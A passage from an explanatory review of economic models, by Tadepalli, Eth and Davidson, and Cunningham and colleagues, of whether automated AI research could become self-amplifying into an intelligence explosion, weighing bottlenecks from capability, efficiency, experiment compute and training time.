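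Fitting the distribution to tasks longer than one hour lowers the capability ratio to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0, so that extra work on one task can't compensate for a shortfall on another, has a similar effect. With both changes, the ratio is about 0.5 and capability becomes the bottleneck. No direct estimate of σ exists, and Tadepalli takes the central value of 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation.

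The finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck also concerns long-run growth, and a different component may limit research today. In the invented company, where AI can do half the tasks and supplies the work of 10,000 researchers, capability limits research, whichever component is growing faster. METR's NanoGPT contest also suggests that capability can be the limit. Agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Cheaper computation would have added little more, because the agents had run out of improvements they could find.

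### Experiments and training

Tadepalli's model includes the computation that runs AI researchers but leaves out what they would need for experiments and for training new models. This is a large omission, since Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Even a million AI researchers would be of limited use if they had to wait for the same chips to test their ideas.

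*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on this point mixed. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion isn't possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to.

Eth and Davidson account for this limit by lowering their best guess for r from between about 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2 when hardware is fixed. They expect AI researchers to partly work around the problem, for example by designing better experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation.

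The time needed to train each new model is another obstacle, since the largest runs take months. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion but not prevent it. If training became 30 times more efficient, a developer could use part of the gain to finish three times sooner and the rest to train a model with ten times as much effective computation.

Eth and Davidson's range is still probably too optimistic if Tadepalli is right about the two components. They raise r, perhaps by as much as a factor of two, because software improvements also make AI more capable, but in Tadepalli's model faster growth in capability can't make up for slow growth in efficiency. However, Tadepalli's model never reaches the point where Eth and Davidson start, when AI can already do all the research and is no longer held back by tasks only humans can do.

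### Measuring the whole loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take a different approach and ask how much each improvement in AI raises the output of AI research. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Progress sustains its own acceleration if:

return to research × rise in research effort per point × points gained per log unit of efficiency > 1

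The first factor is set to 1 because training efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, based on how scores rise with training computation. For the product of the three factors to reach 1, the second must be at least 1/6.5, so each extra point in score has to raise research effort by about 15%.

The best available estimate is a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, which gives a gain per point of ln(4)/16, or 0.087. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would need to have raised research effort almost 12-fold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers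 only people's own work, which is just part of what research needs.

But 9% is an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight, the recent figure would be 17% a point, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on how fast training efficiency improves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate of tenfold a year. Using that instead of threefold would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% average, so the loop would already be sustaining itself. Faster growth in research input would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

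In an extension of their model, Cunningham and colleagues add a second loop, in which lower running costs let a company run more AI researchers. The two loops add together, so the second could push progress over the threshold even if the first were too weak on its own. In Tadepalli's model, by contrast, both conditions have to hold. Cunningham and colleagues think the second loop is weak at present, citing METR's contest results.

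Other estimates of the loop's strength differ widely. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas 15% is less than twice 9%. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR examined private data from Anthropic and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the company's current acceleration.

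Even if METR is right that AI's contribution is large, that wouldn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it speed up. Forecasters would need to know how much each new model adds to research output, how fast efficiency is improving inside the companies, and how much the companies spend on running AI for research. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on that spending.
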